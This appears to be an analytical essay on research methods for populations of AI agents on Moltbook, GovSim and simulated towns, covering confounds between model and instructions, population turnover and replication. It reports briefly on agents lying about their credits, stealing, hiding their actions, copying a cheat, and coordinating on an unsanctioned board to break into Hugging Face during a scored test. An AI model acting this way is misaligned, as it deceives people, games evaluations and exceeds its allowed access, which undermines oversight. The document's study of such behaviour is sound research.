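The redesign should have been the best test because it turned earlier advice into explicit steps. It made replying the top priority, but the share of threads in which the original author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that replies may need more time to increase. That is possible, but so far the main evidence that explicit steps helped is the 0.4-point rise in the share of comments with an upvote.

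Hard limits also differ from instructions because they lower the count even if the agent keeps trying. According to ClawHub's copy of the skill file, the server rejects requests above the limit with an error message. A lower count therefore does not show that the agent changed its behaviour, but logs of rejected requests would show whether it did.

A researcher could test the rule directly in a private copy of the platform. They would give all agents the same sentence, such as "reply to comments on your posts", and randomise whether it appears in the checklist or in the reference file. Any difference in replies would then be due to where the sentence appeared.

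### Instruction-driven and model-driven behaviour

The broadest claim Zerhoudi and colleagues draw from these changes is that instructions drove the behaviour that shifted when the files changed, while the model drove the behaviour that persisted. They attribute agents' similar self-descriptions, agreeable tone, uniform vocabulary and absence from their own threads to the model. The main problem is that they never compared models. They did not know which model most agents used, because only 1.5% of agents named one in their profiles.

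The edits were unlikely to change some of these behaviours. According to ClawHub's copy of the skill file, an agent describes itself when it registers, so a later change to its checklist would not normally alter that description. None of the six edits that Zerhoudi and colleagues describe was about tone. They also call their observations about vocabulary qualitative, so they have no measurements showing that it stayed the same through each edit.

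Other parts of the scaffold could explain the similarities. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) notes that Moltbook agents run on different models, have different degrees of autonomy and each load a persona file called SOUL.md. If many owners kept similar persona files, their agents could sound alike whatever model they ran on. Similar behavior across different models might reflect a habit common to language models, but it could also come from the platform and framework the agents share.

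The models probably changed during the study too, since Anthropic released two new ones in February. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counted public pull requests whose text named the Claude model that helped to write them. Those naming Opus 4.5 fell from 2,348 in January to 782 in February, while those naming Opus 4.6 rose from 13 to 4,639. The owners of Moltbook agents may have switched more slowly than these programmers. If many did switch, the behaviours attributed to the model persisted through a change of model. This is probably because successive models share many habits, in which case persistence cannot identify the cause, although the reasoning that Zerhoudi and colleagues apply to instructions would treat it as evidence against the model.

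The effect of an instruction depends on the model that receives it, so instructions alone may not fully explain a change in tone. A newer model might act on advice that an older one ignored. To separate the effects of the model and the instructions, a researcher would run at least two models with each of two instruction files. If tone differed between the models under both files and stayed the same when only the file changed, it would be reasonable to call the difference model-driven for those models and files.

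### Model release dates as natural experiments

A *natural experiment* treats a change that the researcher did not control as if it were an experimental treatment. Robbes and colleagues propose using model releases this way, for instance by comparing commits made before and after a new version became available. Release dates are public and precise, but owners decide whether and when to switch their agents to the new version.

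When adoption is gradual, a study that covers only a short period can miss a large effect. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) examined the use of em-dashes in medical preprints before and after the release of ChatGPT. Their prevalence stayed at about 4% for three quarters after the release, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. The statistical analysis showed a change in slope but no immediate rise, so a comparison of the weeks just before and after the release would have shown no effect.

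Longer windows create a different problem because they usually include other releases. For the models in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a researcher starting on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next release. Early adopters also differ from other users. *Beyond Code* (2025) warns that whether someone adopts a tool may depend on skill, motivation or project demands, any of which could also affect the outcome.

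The best way to handle gradual adoption is to use each agent's own switching date. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) does something similar with coding agents, dating each software project's adoption from the first month with a pull request by an agent. If the switching dates are unknown, the analyst should at least estimate the new model's share of the population over time and plan for a gradual change in the outcome.

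Hua's study shows how to deal with self-selection when an outside event interrupts access. Developers chose whether to adopt Claude Fable 5, but not when they lost access to it. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to suspend it for 19 days. Hua followed 297 developers who had used it in those three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.

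Fable 5's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1% during the suspension and rose to 27% after access returned. Hua measured the proportion of pull requests that developers merged within seven days. He adjusted for each developer's usual rate and for changes that affected everyone on the same day, and excluded the days just after each switch, when a pull request might contain code from the previous model. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on the merge rate was +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). In a placebo comparison of two periods without the model, the difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1).

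The result rules out a large average gain in merge rates, but the models could still differ greatly. More than nine in ten pull requests were merged even without Fable 5, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% had been merged by their own author, so the merge rate mostly reflects whether developers accepted their own agents' work.

Hua also studied ordinary upgrades, in which developers chose when to switch. Across five of them, the merge rate fell by 0.9 points among developers who switched and by 0.7 points among those who did not. Without the second figure, a reader might attribute the decline to the new models. The largest fall followed the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the same day that Anthropic added the length limits to Claude Code. Hua names those limits as a possible cause.

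Often, too few developers switch models in a single upgrade to measure its effect. Hua estimates that detecting a change of three points would take between 650 and 1,500 developers who switched, and the largest upgrade had 458. Pooling several releases gives a more precise average, but it can hide the fact that different models had opposite effects.

Another of Hua's calculations does not carry over to interacting agents. Fable 5's share of pull requests was 54 percentage points higher on average when developers had access to it. Dividing the effect of access on the merge rate by 0.54 gives an effect of about 2.7 percentage points for pull requests that used the model. This is valid only if access affects the merge rate solely through those pull requests.

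In a market, updating some agents would usually affect the others too. If 30% of seller agents move to a model that bargains harder, and buyers respond by making lower first offers to every seller, sellers on the old model will also close fewer deals. Dividing the market-wide change by 0.3 would attribute those lost deals to the upgraded sellers. Subtracting the change among the other sellers would also be wrong, because it would remove part of the update's effect. The analyst can still estimate the effect on the market as a whole, preferably by comparing several markets that adopted the model at different speeds and checking that their earlier trends were similar.

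## Separating a change in who is present from a change in how they behave

A platform's average can change because its agents behave differently or because different agents are active. Comparing the average before and after can't distinguish these causes. When agents interact, even an exact record of who was present may not be enough to distinguish them.

### How an average falls although no agent has changed

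Suppose that a platform has two kinds of agent, A and B, which meet in pairs at random. Two A agents cooperate in 90% of their meetings, an A and a B in 50%, and two B agents in 30%. If A's share of the population is p, the cooperation rate for the whole platform is

0.9p² + 0.5 × 2p(1 − p) + 0.3(1 − p)²

When A makes up 80% of the population, the rate is 0.748. If A's share falls to 30%, the rate drops to 0.438, even though every agent treats each kind of partner exactly as before.

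Now suppose that the provider of A also releases an update, after which two A agents cooperate in only 70% of their meetings.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| A's share is 80% | 0.748 | 0.620 |
| A's share is 30% | 0.438 | 0.420 |

The platform's figure fell by 0.328, from 0.748 to 0.420. If the researcher calculates the effect of the update first and the change in mix second, the update accounts for 0.128 of the fall. In the opposite order, it accounts for only 0.018. The order matters because the update affects only meetings between two A agents, which make up 64% of meetings in the original population and 9% in the later one.

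Both figures are correct, but they measure the update's effect on different populations. The update would have lowered the outcome by 0.128 in the original population, while withdrawing it now would raise the outcome by only 0.018. A researcher who wants a single split can average the two orders, which attributes 0.073 of the fall to behaviour and 0.255 to the mix. These averages add up to the whole fall and favour neither order, but no decision about the platform would produce a change of 0.073, so it is better to publish all four cells of the table as well.

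The split also depends on how the researcher defines a kind of agent. If kinds are defined by model snapshot, the updated A agents are a new kind, and the entire fall of 0.328 is a change in mix. If they are defined by account or owner, the update is a change in behaviour. The researcher should choose the definition before looking at the results.

### Who met whom

The calculation needs a record of each meeting in both periods, with the two participants, the kind each belonged to and the outcome. Each kind's average cooperation rate is not enough, because it also depends on which agents that kind meets. In the example without the update, the rate falls from 82% to 62% for A agents and from 46% to 36% for B agents, because both kinds meet more B agents in the later period. Demographers often compare death rates by weighting each age group's rate by its share of the population. That method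 would attribute half of the fall in cooperation here to changed behaviour, although no agent had changed.

Changes in behavior are also harder to estimate precisely for rare pairings. If a study recorded 1,000 random meetings in each period, only about 90 in the later period would be between two A agents, and the estimated drop of 0.20 in their cooperation would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.10.

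Agents may also choose their partners. If A agents in the later population met only A agents, and B agents only B agents, cooperation without the update would be 0.480 instead of 0.438. The update would then lower cooperation by 0.060 instead of 0.018, because meetings between two A agents would be 30% of the total. The researcher can account for this by replacing p² and the other terms with the observed shares of each pairing and treating a change in who meets whom as a third cause. On Moltbook, the feed strongly influences these pairings. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, so a new rule for displaying fresh posts could quickly change who meets whom.

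Agents that respond to the whole group are harder to deal with. Suppose the provider never updated A, but A agents became less cooperative with each other because they had read so many posts by B agents. The records could be identical to those in the example, and the averaged split would still attribute 0.073 to behaviour, although A agents would have gone on cooperating if the mix had stayed the same. The value of 0.620 in the table would also be wrong, because it assumes that A agents would behave in the original population as they do in the later one. Only an experiment can show whether the change in mix altered how A agents behave. For example, researchers could run the same fixed A agents in two private copies of the platform, one with 80% A agents and one with 30%.

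### Four models in one simulated town

Akkil and colleagues' simulated towns come close to such an experiment. Their agents had to earn credits to stay alive, and the rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. In the mixed town, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran two of the ten agents, GPT-5-mini ran two, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash ran three each. The published numbers come from one run of each town, though repeat runs had broadly the same outcomes.

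The ten Claude agents in the all-Claude town committed no crimes, while the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions. One of those two, Kade, committed all three, though Donmez (2026) wrote for the news agency Anadolu that Claude agents in the mixed society began engaging in theft, coercion and other misconduct. Kade's role description told it to take the risks that other agents avoid. The all-Claude town also had a Kade with the same model and role, and it committed no crimes. If the two Kades were equally active and equally inclined to crime, there would be a one in eight chance that three independent crimes all happened in the mixed town.

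Deception by Claude agents changed in the opposite direction. In the Claude town, the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed that it had some. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have produced three or four cases, but none of the 12 confirmed deceptions there came from a Claude agent. Whether mixing made the Claude agents behave worse therefore depends on which misconduct researchers count.

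The Grok agents committed crimes at a far lower rate in the mixed town than in their own, which is better evidence that the mix of agents affects behavior. However, they filled only three roles in the mixed town and ten in their own, so some of the difference could come from which roles they had.

The mixed town also shows how agents' deaths can be mistaken for better behavior. Its crime count rose steeply and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to either saturation or restraint that developed within the group. But according to Akkil and colleagues' summary on the company's website, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. The agents lost included Mira, which ran on Gemini and had committed 102 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown by agent. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The three remaining agents included both that ran on Claude, the least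 criminal model, so the town would have had few new crimes even if no agent had learned restraint.

### How fast Moltbook's population turned over

After its launch peak of about 124,000 active agents a week, Moltbook's population shrank and almost no new agents joined. De Marzo and colleagues found that by early October, agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were becoming active for the first time. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports 175,036 agents by 29 March, about 95% of the number De Marzo and colleagues had found by October. If the two datasets have similar coverage, nearly every agent that had ever been active by October arrived in the first nine weeks.

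Coverage varies both between datasets and within them. Zerhoudi and colleagues observed 120,852 agents in 40 days, fewer than De Marzo and colleagues counted in the busiest week alone. De Marzo and colleagues' crawler captured nearly all posts at launch but only about 85% of new ones from June. A researcher who combined these datasets could mistake a change of crawler for a change in the population.

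Early accounts of Moltbook's activity also conflict. The author's note in *The Moltbook Illusion*, dated 12 February, describes the platform as having "largely wound down by February 6". *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, also from February 2026, describes an early burst followed by high, fairly stable activity. Comments did collapse after the first week of February, but posts reached their daily record on 11 or 12 February. The October figures fit neither description well, since the platform was still active but had far fewer agents.

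*Let There Be Claws* (2026) followed 15,082 accounts and found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last action. Only 13.1% were still active after 72 hours. The average lifespan fell from 85 hours among the earliest accounts to 0.7 hours among the latest, but part of this decline occurs because data collection ended. An account that first appears in the last 12 hours of collection cannot have a measured lifespan of more than 12 hours, however long it stays on the platform.

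A few very active accounts can matter more than thousands that are only briefly active. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments up to 5 February, posting nearly all of theirs on that day, and 0.5% in the days after. They commented on average about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. If the others kept the same habits, the departure of these four would raise the platform's average response time from about 100 minutes to 143. The relevant share for each kind of agent is therefore its share of the activity under study, which can differ greatly from its share of accounts.

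### Human influence on the accounts

The population mix also includes the people behind the accounts. Wiz's security investigation, *Hacking Moltbook*, found about 17,000 of them. If one of these people changes a shared prompt or loses interest, dozens of accounts may change or stop on the same day. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But someone who owns a fleet does not necessarily write its posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* notes that Moltbook does not verify whether an account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

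*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to infer from timing whether an account's agent is acting autonomously or being prompted by a person. Since OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, autonomous agents should post at regular intervals, and manual prompting should make the timing irregular. The paper divides the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts by their mean. It labels accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were labeled autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced. The remaining 82% of all accounts had too few posts to classify.

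There are two good reasons to doubt these percentages. First, an agent that wakes on schedule but posts only when it finds something to say will look irregular. If it posts at each waking with probability q, its ratio is √(1 − q), so it must post at more than three-quarters of its wakings to count as autonomous. Second, the site's outage, which the paper puts at 44 hours, inflates the ratio. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for 14 days, except during the outage, would have a ratio of about 1.02 and count as human-influenced. The only filter the paper describes removes intervals shorter than one second, so the gap left by the outage was apparently included. The outage may help explain why the autonomous share was 48% and 39% in two shorter windows after the restart, when no interval spanned it.

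Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that lasted to the end of their data, but they interpret it as a sign of automation. These accounts acted in rapid bursts, typically with less than four minutes between actions and often less than one minute. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too short for someone to have prompted each action by hand.

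The paper checks its method mainly against what happened after the outage, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which the paper attributes to autonomous agents having to wait for their owners. But it attributes the high autonomous share over the next few days to such agents needing no reconfiguration. These explanations can't both be right, so the restart only weakly supports the labels.

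The same data include a real case of two changes almost cancelling out. When the observation period grew from 10 to 14 days, the autonomous share fell by 4.7 percentage points because some accounts proved less regular than they had seemed, but newcomers with regular timing raised it by 4.6 points. The share barely moved, even though 474 of the 629 accounts first labelled autonomous posted nothing in the added days.

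### Agents that stay, leave and arrive

When nobody knows which models the agents run on, a researcher can still follow accounts. Let S₁ and S₂ be the earlier and later averages for accounts active in both periods. Let L be the earlier average for the accounts that left, N the later average for the newcomers, and l and n the shares of these two groups in their own periods. The change in the platform's average is then

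(S₂ − S₁) + l(S₁ − L) + n(N − S₂)

Suppose that half of 100 agents reply to 20% of comments and half to 60%, so the average is 40%. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second leave, the average rises to 52%. The agents that stayed averaged 52% all along, so the whole rise comes from departures. A study that looked only at long-lived accounts would find no change in their behaviour, but would overestimate the starting average as 52% instead of 40%.

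In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used a related approach to study how Moltbook's communities developed their own ways of writing. They measured the similarity of posts within 42 submolts over 18 weeks. Posts grew more alike in 23 submolts (clearly in 12) and clearly less alike in eight. But agents active in at least 10 of the weeks did not become more alike in any of the converging submolts. Newcomers' first posts already resembled their chosen submolt more than a randomly chosen one (average similarity 0.47 against 0.34). Agents that wrote more like their community also stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks against 3.4).

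Li and colleagues conclude that communities attract and keep compatible agents, and that individual agents do not adapt. The evidence against gradual adaptation is fairly strong, but an agent could also adapt immediately. A language model that has just read a submolt's posts can imitate them in its first post, and an agent posting in a cybersecurity forum will naturally write about cybersecurity. Either would make newcomers look compatible on arrival. The researchers compared first posts with agents' profile descriptions, which explained only 5.6% of the variation in similarity, but short profiles may contain little information about how an agent writes. A better test would compare posts that the same agent wrote in different submolts in the same week, because a change in style between submolts would show that the agent was adapting.

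An account can also keep its name while its owner changes the model behind it. The term S₂ − S₁ therefore combines the effects of adaptation, model updates and scaffold changes. Li and colleagues subtracted the platform's average drift each week to remove the effect of updates, and 21 submolts still showed significant convergence. Subtracting the average removes an update's effect only if that effect was the same in every submolt. If one submolt had mostly Claude agents and another mostly GPT agents, a new Claude model would affect the two differently.

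### Which models the agents run on

Data on each model's share of usage would fill this gap, but the public Moltbook datasets don't include it. These shares can change quickly in coding, where Opus 4.6 overtook Opus 4.5 within a month in Hua's counts of pull requests. But those counts cover only developers whose pull requests name the model, so they would be a poor estimate of the mix of models on a social network.

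Usage figures from a model provider or gateway would have a similar weakness. They usually count tokens or requests from all customers, so an agent that reasons at length counts for more than one that answers briefly, and most of the traffic may be unrelated to the platform under study.

Small errors in the estimated shares can lead to the wrong conclusion. In the worked example, suppose a researcher knows the original pair rates but later sees only the platform's average of 0.420. If A's share is 30%, unchanged behaviour would give 0.438, so the researcher would correctly infer that something besides the mix had changed. But if A's share is 26.5%, the change in mix alone would give 0.420. An error of 3.5 percentage points in the estimated share is therefore enough to hide the update completely, or to suggest one that never happened.

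## Replicating a study after its agents have been retired

Researchers can check a published finding about agents in three ways. In a *re-analysis*, they repeat or vary the calculations on the stored data. In a *re-run*, they put the same agents in the same setting again. In a *follow-up*, they study the same question with current agents.

| | What it can show | What a different result may mean |
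|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Whether the published numbers follow from the data | An error, or a result that depends on choices in the analysis |
| Re-run | Whether the same agents behave that way again | Chance, an unrecorded difference in the set-up, or a flaw in the original |
| Follow-up | Whether the finding holds for agents in use now | The agents have changed, or the finding was never right |

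Only a re-run can show that the original result was sound, because a re-analysis uses the same runs, including anything unusual about them, and a follow-up uses different agents. The follow-up is the only one of the three that gives direct evidence about current agents. If nobody re-ran a study before its agents disappeared and a follow-up then gets a different result, readers can't tell whether the agents changed or the original study was wrong.

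Robbes and colleagues point out that a model's output varies between runs even with a fixed random seed, so a re-run has to compare rates or averages.

### What stored data can settle

Re-analysis is already routine for some research on people. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) describe events in which teams choose a published paper, study the data and code that its authors posted, and submit a standardised report. The same approach works for agents long after they are retired, and it can reveal analytical choices that change the results. Robbes and colleagues cite a website that tracks coding agents' pull requests. According to the site, developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's as of October 2025. Excluding drafts raised Copilot's figure to 93.1%, because Copilot opens drafts early and revises them in public.

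Stored records are sometimes all that outsiders will ever have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Outsiders cannot run those agents again. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

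Records can establish facts like these, but the agents' motives are harder to determine. METR concluded that most of them seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in stealing the answers. A re-run could test this by telling the agents how the scoring works and seeing whether they still attack. It could also remove the message board to find out whether the attack depended on it. The records also can't show how often such an attack would happen. Although there were 1,200 agents, there was only one incident, and METR investigated it because it had happened.

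### GovSim, re-run and followed up

Researchers have both re-run GovSim and done follow-up studies, which is rare. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced the simulation. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, and the lake collapses if fewer than five tons are left. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or ten tons per agent. If every agent takes 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month.

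Piatti and colleagues found that only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained a shared resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. They also found that groups lasted longer with *universalization*, a prompt that asks agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) tested both claims on eight of the original models. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted the full 12 months, while the other six emptied the lake within two. Every model passed or failed as it had in the original study. With the universalization prompt, GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models also lasted 12 months.

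The re-run is good evidence that the original results were not a fluke, but Curvo and colleagues ran each model only three times per condition and used only the fishery, one of three scenarios. If a model survived all three runs, its true survival rate could still be as low as 29%. The re-run was also harder than it should have been because the original code, though public, had outdated dependencies and broken set-up files. Its developers fixed these after the team contacted them.

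A later follow-up contradicted one of the two claims, that only the largest models cooperate. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested recent small open models and found that some could sustain the resource, particularly a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This result might have cast doubt on the original experiment, but given the earlier re-run, the more likely explanation is that small models improved. The claim was right about the models of 2024 but did not hold for small models in general.

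The replication reproduced the universalization result but undermined its explanation. Silverio and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the numbers in the prompt and little to the moral principle. The prompt gives agents the amount the group can take before stocks fall, so they don't have to calculate it. Repeating only the original conditions would have reproduced the gain without showing this. The team found it by testing other prompts, some with explicit numbers and some with only abstract ethical advice.

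Not all newer models can sustain a shared resource in GovSim. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them in a modified version, mainly to study agents that write their own laws. With no laws and plentiful fish, GPT-5.4 Mini kept the fish stock from collapsing in all five runs, the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

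These numbers are not directly comparable with the original ones, because Rehm changed the rules. An agent that can't cover seven tons a month, from its catch or its savings, leaves the game permanently. Groups running Mistral Large 3 never overfished and always reached the last month, but on average only 1.6 of their five agents reached it. By GovSim's survival measures, those groups would have counted as complete successes.

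### Why a re-run soon becomes impossible

The most obvious obstacle is that providers withdraw models. The table summarises the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
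| Access after retirement | Paid dedicated capacity in some cases | None as a rule; Claude Opus 3 is an exception |
| Preservation of weights | No commitment in its deprecation policy | At least for the lifetime of the company |

OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the last two dated snapshots of GPT-4o, which it plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. An earlier version of OpenAI's schedule, *Deprecations*, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o snapshot. Researchers who want to repeat the GovSim experiments on OpenAI's standard service therefore have little time left. Vaid found that 86% of GPT-4.1 agents copied an accepted cheat, and that experiment will be just as hard to repeat from mid-January.

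Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 about a year after the dates in their names. It scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, less than three months after Rehm published results on that model. These dates apply to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain available there for longer.

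Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number. The company keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models available again at some point. Until then, the weights help outside researchers only if Anthropic grants access or runs the experiment for them. Anthropic has reopened Claude Opus 3 to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers, but does not promise the same for other models.

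A company can also remove a model from a product long before removing it from the API. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eleven months before the date it later set for the API. During those months, a researcher could still call the model, but without ChatGPT's scaffold.

An agent's scaffold can stop working even when its model is still available. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API, which developers had used to build agents, to close in August 2026, and its Agent Builder to close three months later. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so an old script that sets one will stop working unless it specifies an earlier version. Agents that search the web or fetch an instruction file from a platform depend on servers that the researcher doesn't control. Saving copies of what those servers returned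 helps, but an agent in a re-run may request a page that nobody saved.

The population is the hardest part to restore. Re-running Moltbook's launch would require the models and prompts that about 17,000 owners chose, most of which nobody recorded. It would also require the same people reacting to the same news. A smaller private copy with substitute agents would be a new experiment. If it gave a different result, the cause could be the scale, the substitute agents or a flaw in the original study.

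For most field studies, the practical answer is to re-run whatever can be isolated, and to do so before publication, while the agents still exist. A second team could repeat one central comparison in a private repository or marketplace, using the recorded snapshots and prompts. This would test the part of the explanation that concerns the agents, but it would not validate the findings about the platform.

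### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers who have a copy of a model's weights can keep running it after its developer retires it. Robbes and colleagues therefore suggest using open agents in some studies so that others can rerun them, even though this means having less data. They also note that the traces on GitHub come overwhelmingly from closed systems, so open agents may not represent the ones developers mostly use.

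In GovSim, the choice of substitute model would have determined the result. When Curvo and colleagues re-ran the study, every open model small enough for their own hardware failed the fishery scenario without the universalization prompt. DeepSeek-V3 did as well as GPT-4-turbo, but with 671 billion parameters it was too large for them to host. They used the developer's API instead, and so still depended on a provider, which open weights were supposed to make unnecessary. Silverio and colleagues' results suggest that a much smaller open model could now pass the same test.

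Two models can pass the same test without being interchangeable. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both survived all 12 months, but GPT-4o agents caught about 60% as much fish as GPT-4-turbo agents. A study could treat the two as equivalent if it measured only survival, but not if it measured how well agents use a resource.

The differences can grow when agents interact with other models. Curvo and colleagues placed one GPT-4o-mini agent, which tends to overfish in the first month, in groups with four stronger agents. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake lasted 12 months in every run. With four GPT-4-turbo agents, it lasted 3.7 months on average, although GPT-4-turbo had scored slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 when each was grouped only with copies of itself. Each mixed group seems to have had only three runs, and with so few, chance alone would make every run in one set outlast every run in the other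 about one time in ten. Still, the result suggests that testing a substitute only among copies of itself may not show how it will perform in a mixed group.

It is safer to compare the open substitute with the hosted model before the hosted model is retired, using the same partners and the same changes in conditions for both. A substitute that matches the hosted model's average behavior but reacts differently to a new instruction will mislead researchers studying the effects of instructions. Where the two models differ, researchers can still use the open model to support claims about that model, which others can check.

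### A follow-up that changed too much

Emergence AI released a second version of its simulated towns in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that it ran for 16 days in seven identical worlds, each with different agents. The first version ran for 15 days in five towns. Emergence also added disruptive events to the second version, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents accepted false information without checking it, tried to hide what they were doing and voted to "kill" another agent.

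The line-up of agents and the events both changed between the two simulations, so comparing the simulations can't show which change caused a difference in behaviour. Running the original agents with the new events, and the new agents without those events, would separate the two effects. Emergence could still carry out part of this test, since Anthropic has not announced a retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran one of the original towns.

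The researchers also said the new simulation showed that agents adapt over time as they interact. Testing that claim would require a matching simulation without the attacks.

### Repeating a study in waves

A *wave* is one round of data collection in a study repeated with the same measures. Robbes and colleagues recommend revisiting some studies of coding agents regularly, because data about agents go out of date faster than most software data. De Marzo and colleagues' extended Moltbook study shows how much a longer series can add, but most studies will need to plan for later waves from the start.

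A replication has to use the same measures as the original study, including the code that calculates them. Studies can easily end up measuring different things, as happened with GovSim's "over-usage" score. According to Rehm, the score flags an agent only when its catch exceeds what the whole group could sustainably take, which is 50 tons from a full lake. Over-usage by that definition never exceeded 1.08% in Rehm's runs, although Haiku 4.5 groups without laws overfished every month. Rehm therefore replaced the score with the share of months in which the group's total catch was too high.

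Curvo and colleagues must have calculated over-usage differently. They report 100% for GPT-4o-mini in the standard fishery, where the lake collapsed in the first month and all five agents caught the same amount. Each can have caught at most 20 tons, so the threshold must have been lower than 50, perhaps an equal share of ten. A reader who compared the two papers could conclude that newer agents had almost stopped overfishing, when much of the difference comes from the formula. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps five metrics from the original benchmark while testing later models. When an old measure stops being informative, researchers should keep reporting it alongside the new one.

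A study should run old and new agents side by side for at least one wave. Suppose that agents on an old model close 60% of negotiations in the first wave. In the second wave they close 52%, and agents on a new model close 57%. Without the overlap, the researcher would see a fall of three points and might blame the new model. The overlap shows that the new model closes five points more than the old one under current conditions, and that something other than the model change lowered the old model's rate by eight points.

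Error accumulates over a long series of overlaps. With 400 negotiations per model in each wave, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. After four replacements, the estimated difference between the first model and the fifth has a standard error of about 7 points. Keeping one open-weight agent in every wave links the first wave directly to the last, and also helps researchers detect whether changes in the partners have altered the comparison.

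Automation makes later waves more likely. Robbes and colleagues warn that studies with manual annotation are harder to revisit, and suggest that language models can do part of the work. But a hosted model that classifies posts will also be retired. Researchers can instead use a classifier they store themselves and check it in each wave against the same few hundred hand-labelled posts. If they have to replace it, they should run the new classifier on the old data too.

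For coding agents, part of this infrastructure exists. The shared repository that Robbes and colleagues started contains scripts for gathering sample data and a list of about 10,000 projects that showed signs of agent use in October 2025. Studying those projects again would show how early adopters changed. A replication also needs a new sample, because projects that adopted agents later may differ from the early adopters.

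Researchers should decide in advance which events will start a new wave, so that they don't collect data only when they expect an interesting result. The thresholds in this example are illustrative.

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| A provider announces the retirement of a model in the study | Old and new models together, before the shutdown |
| A scaffold adopts a new default model | The old and new defaults |
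| A platform rewrites its instruction file | Both versions of the file, in a private copy |
| A probe detects a change larger than the preset limit | The full set of measures |
| One kind of agent gains or loses ten points of the population | The full set, with the new population mix |
| Six months pass without any of these | The full set |

The last row matters because running waves only after known changes would not show how much results vary at other times. The first row is a backstop. With a wave every 90 days and 60 days' notice of retirement, a model has about a one-in-three chance of disappearing before the next scheduled wave. It is better to add each new model soon after its release, while the old one is still available.

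### Costs and privacy

Overlap roughly doubles the number of agent runs in a wave, which quickly limits what a small team can do. Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time and paid the API fees themselves. They left out the Claude models because of the price and several large open models because of hardware limits. A team with a similar budget could repeat one central comparison in every wave and repeat the full study only for the largest changes.

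Stored logs of an agent's notes and tool results can contain its owner's emails, calendar entries and passwords, as well as messages from people who never agreed to take part. Replacing account names does little to protect the people behind public posts, because anyone can search for the text and find the account. Researchers can keep the full logs under restricted access and publish a redacted copy with the code. Running the analysis on both copies before publication would show whether the redaction changes the results.

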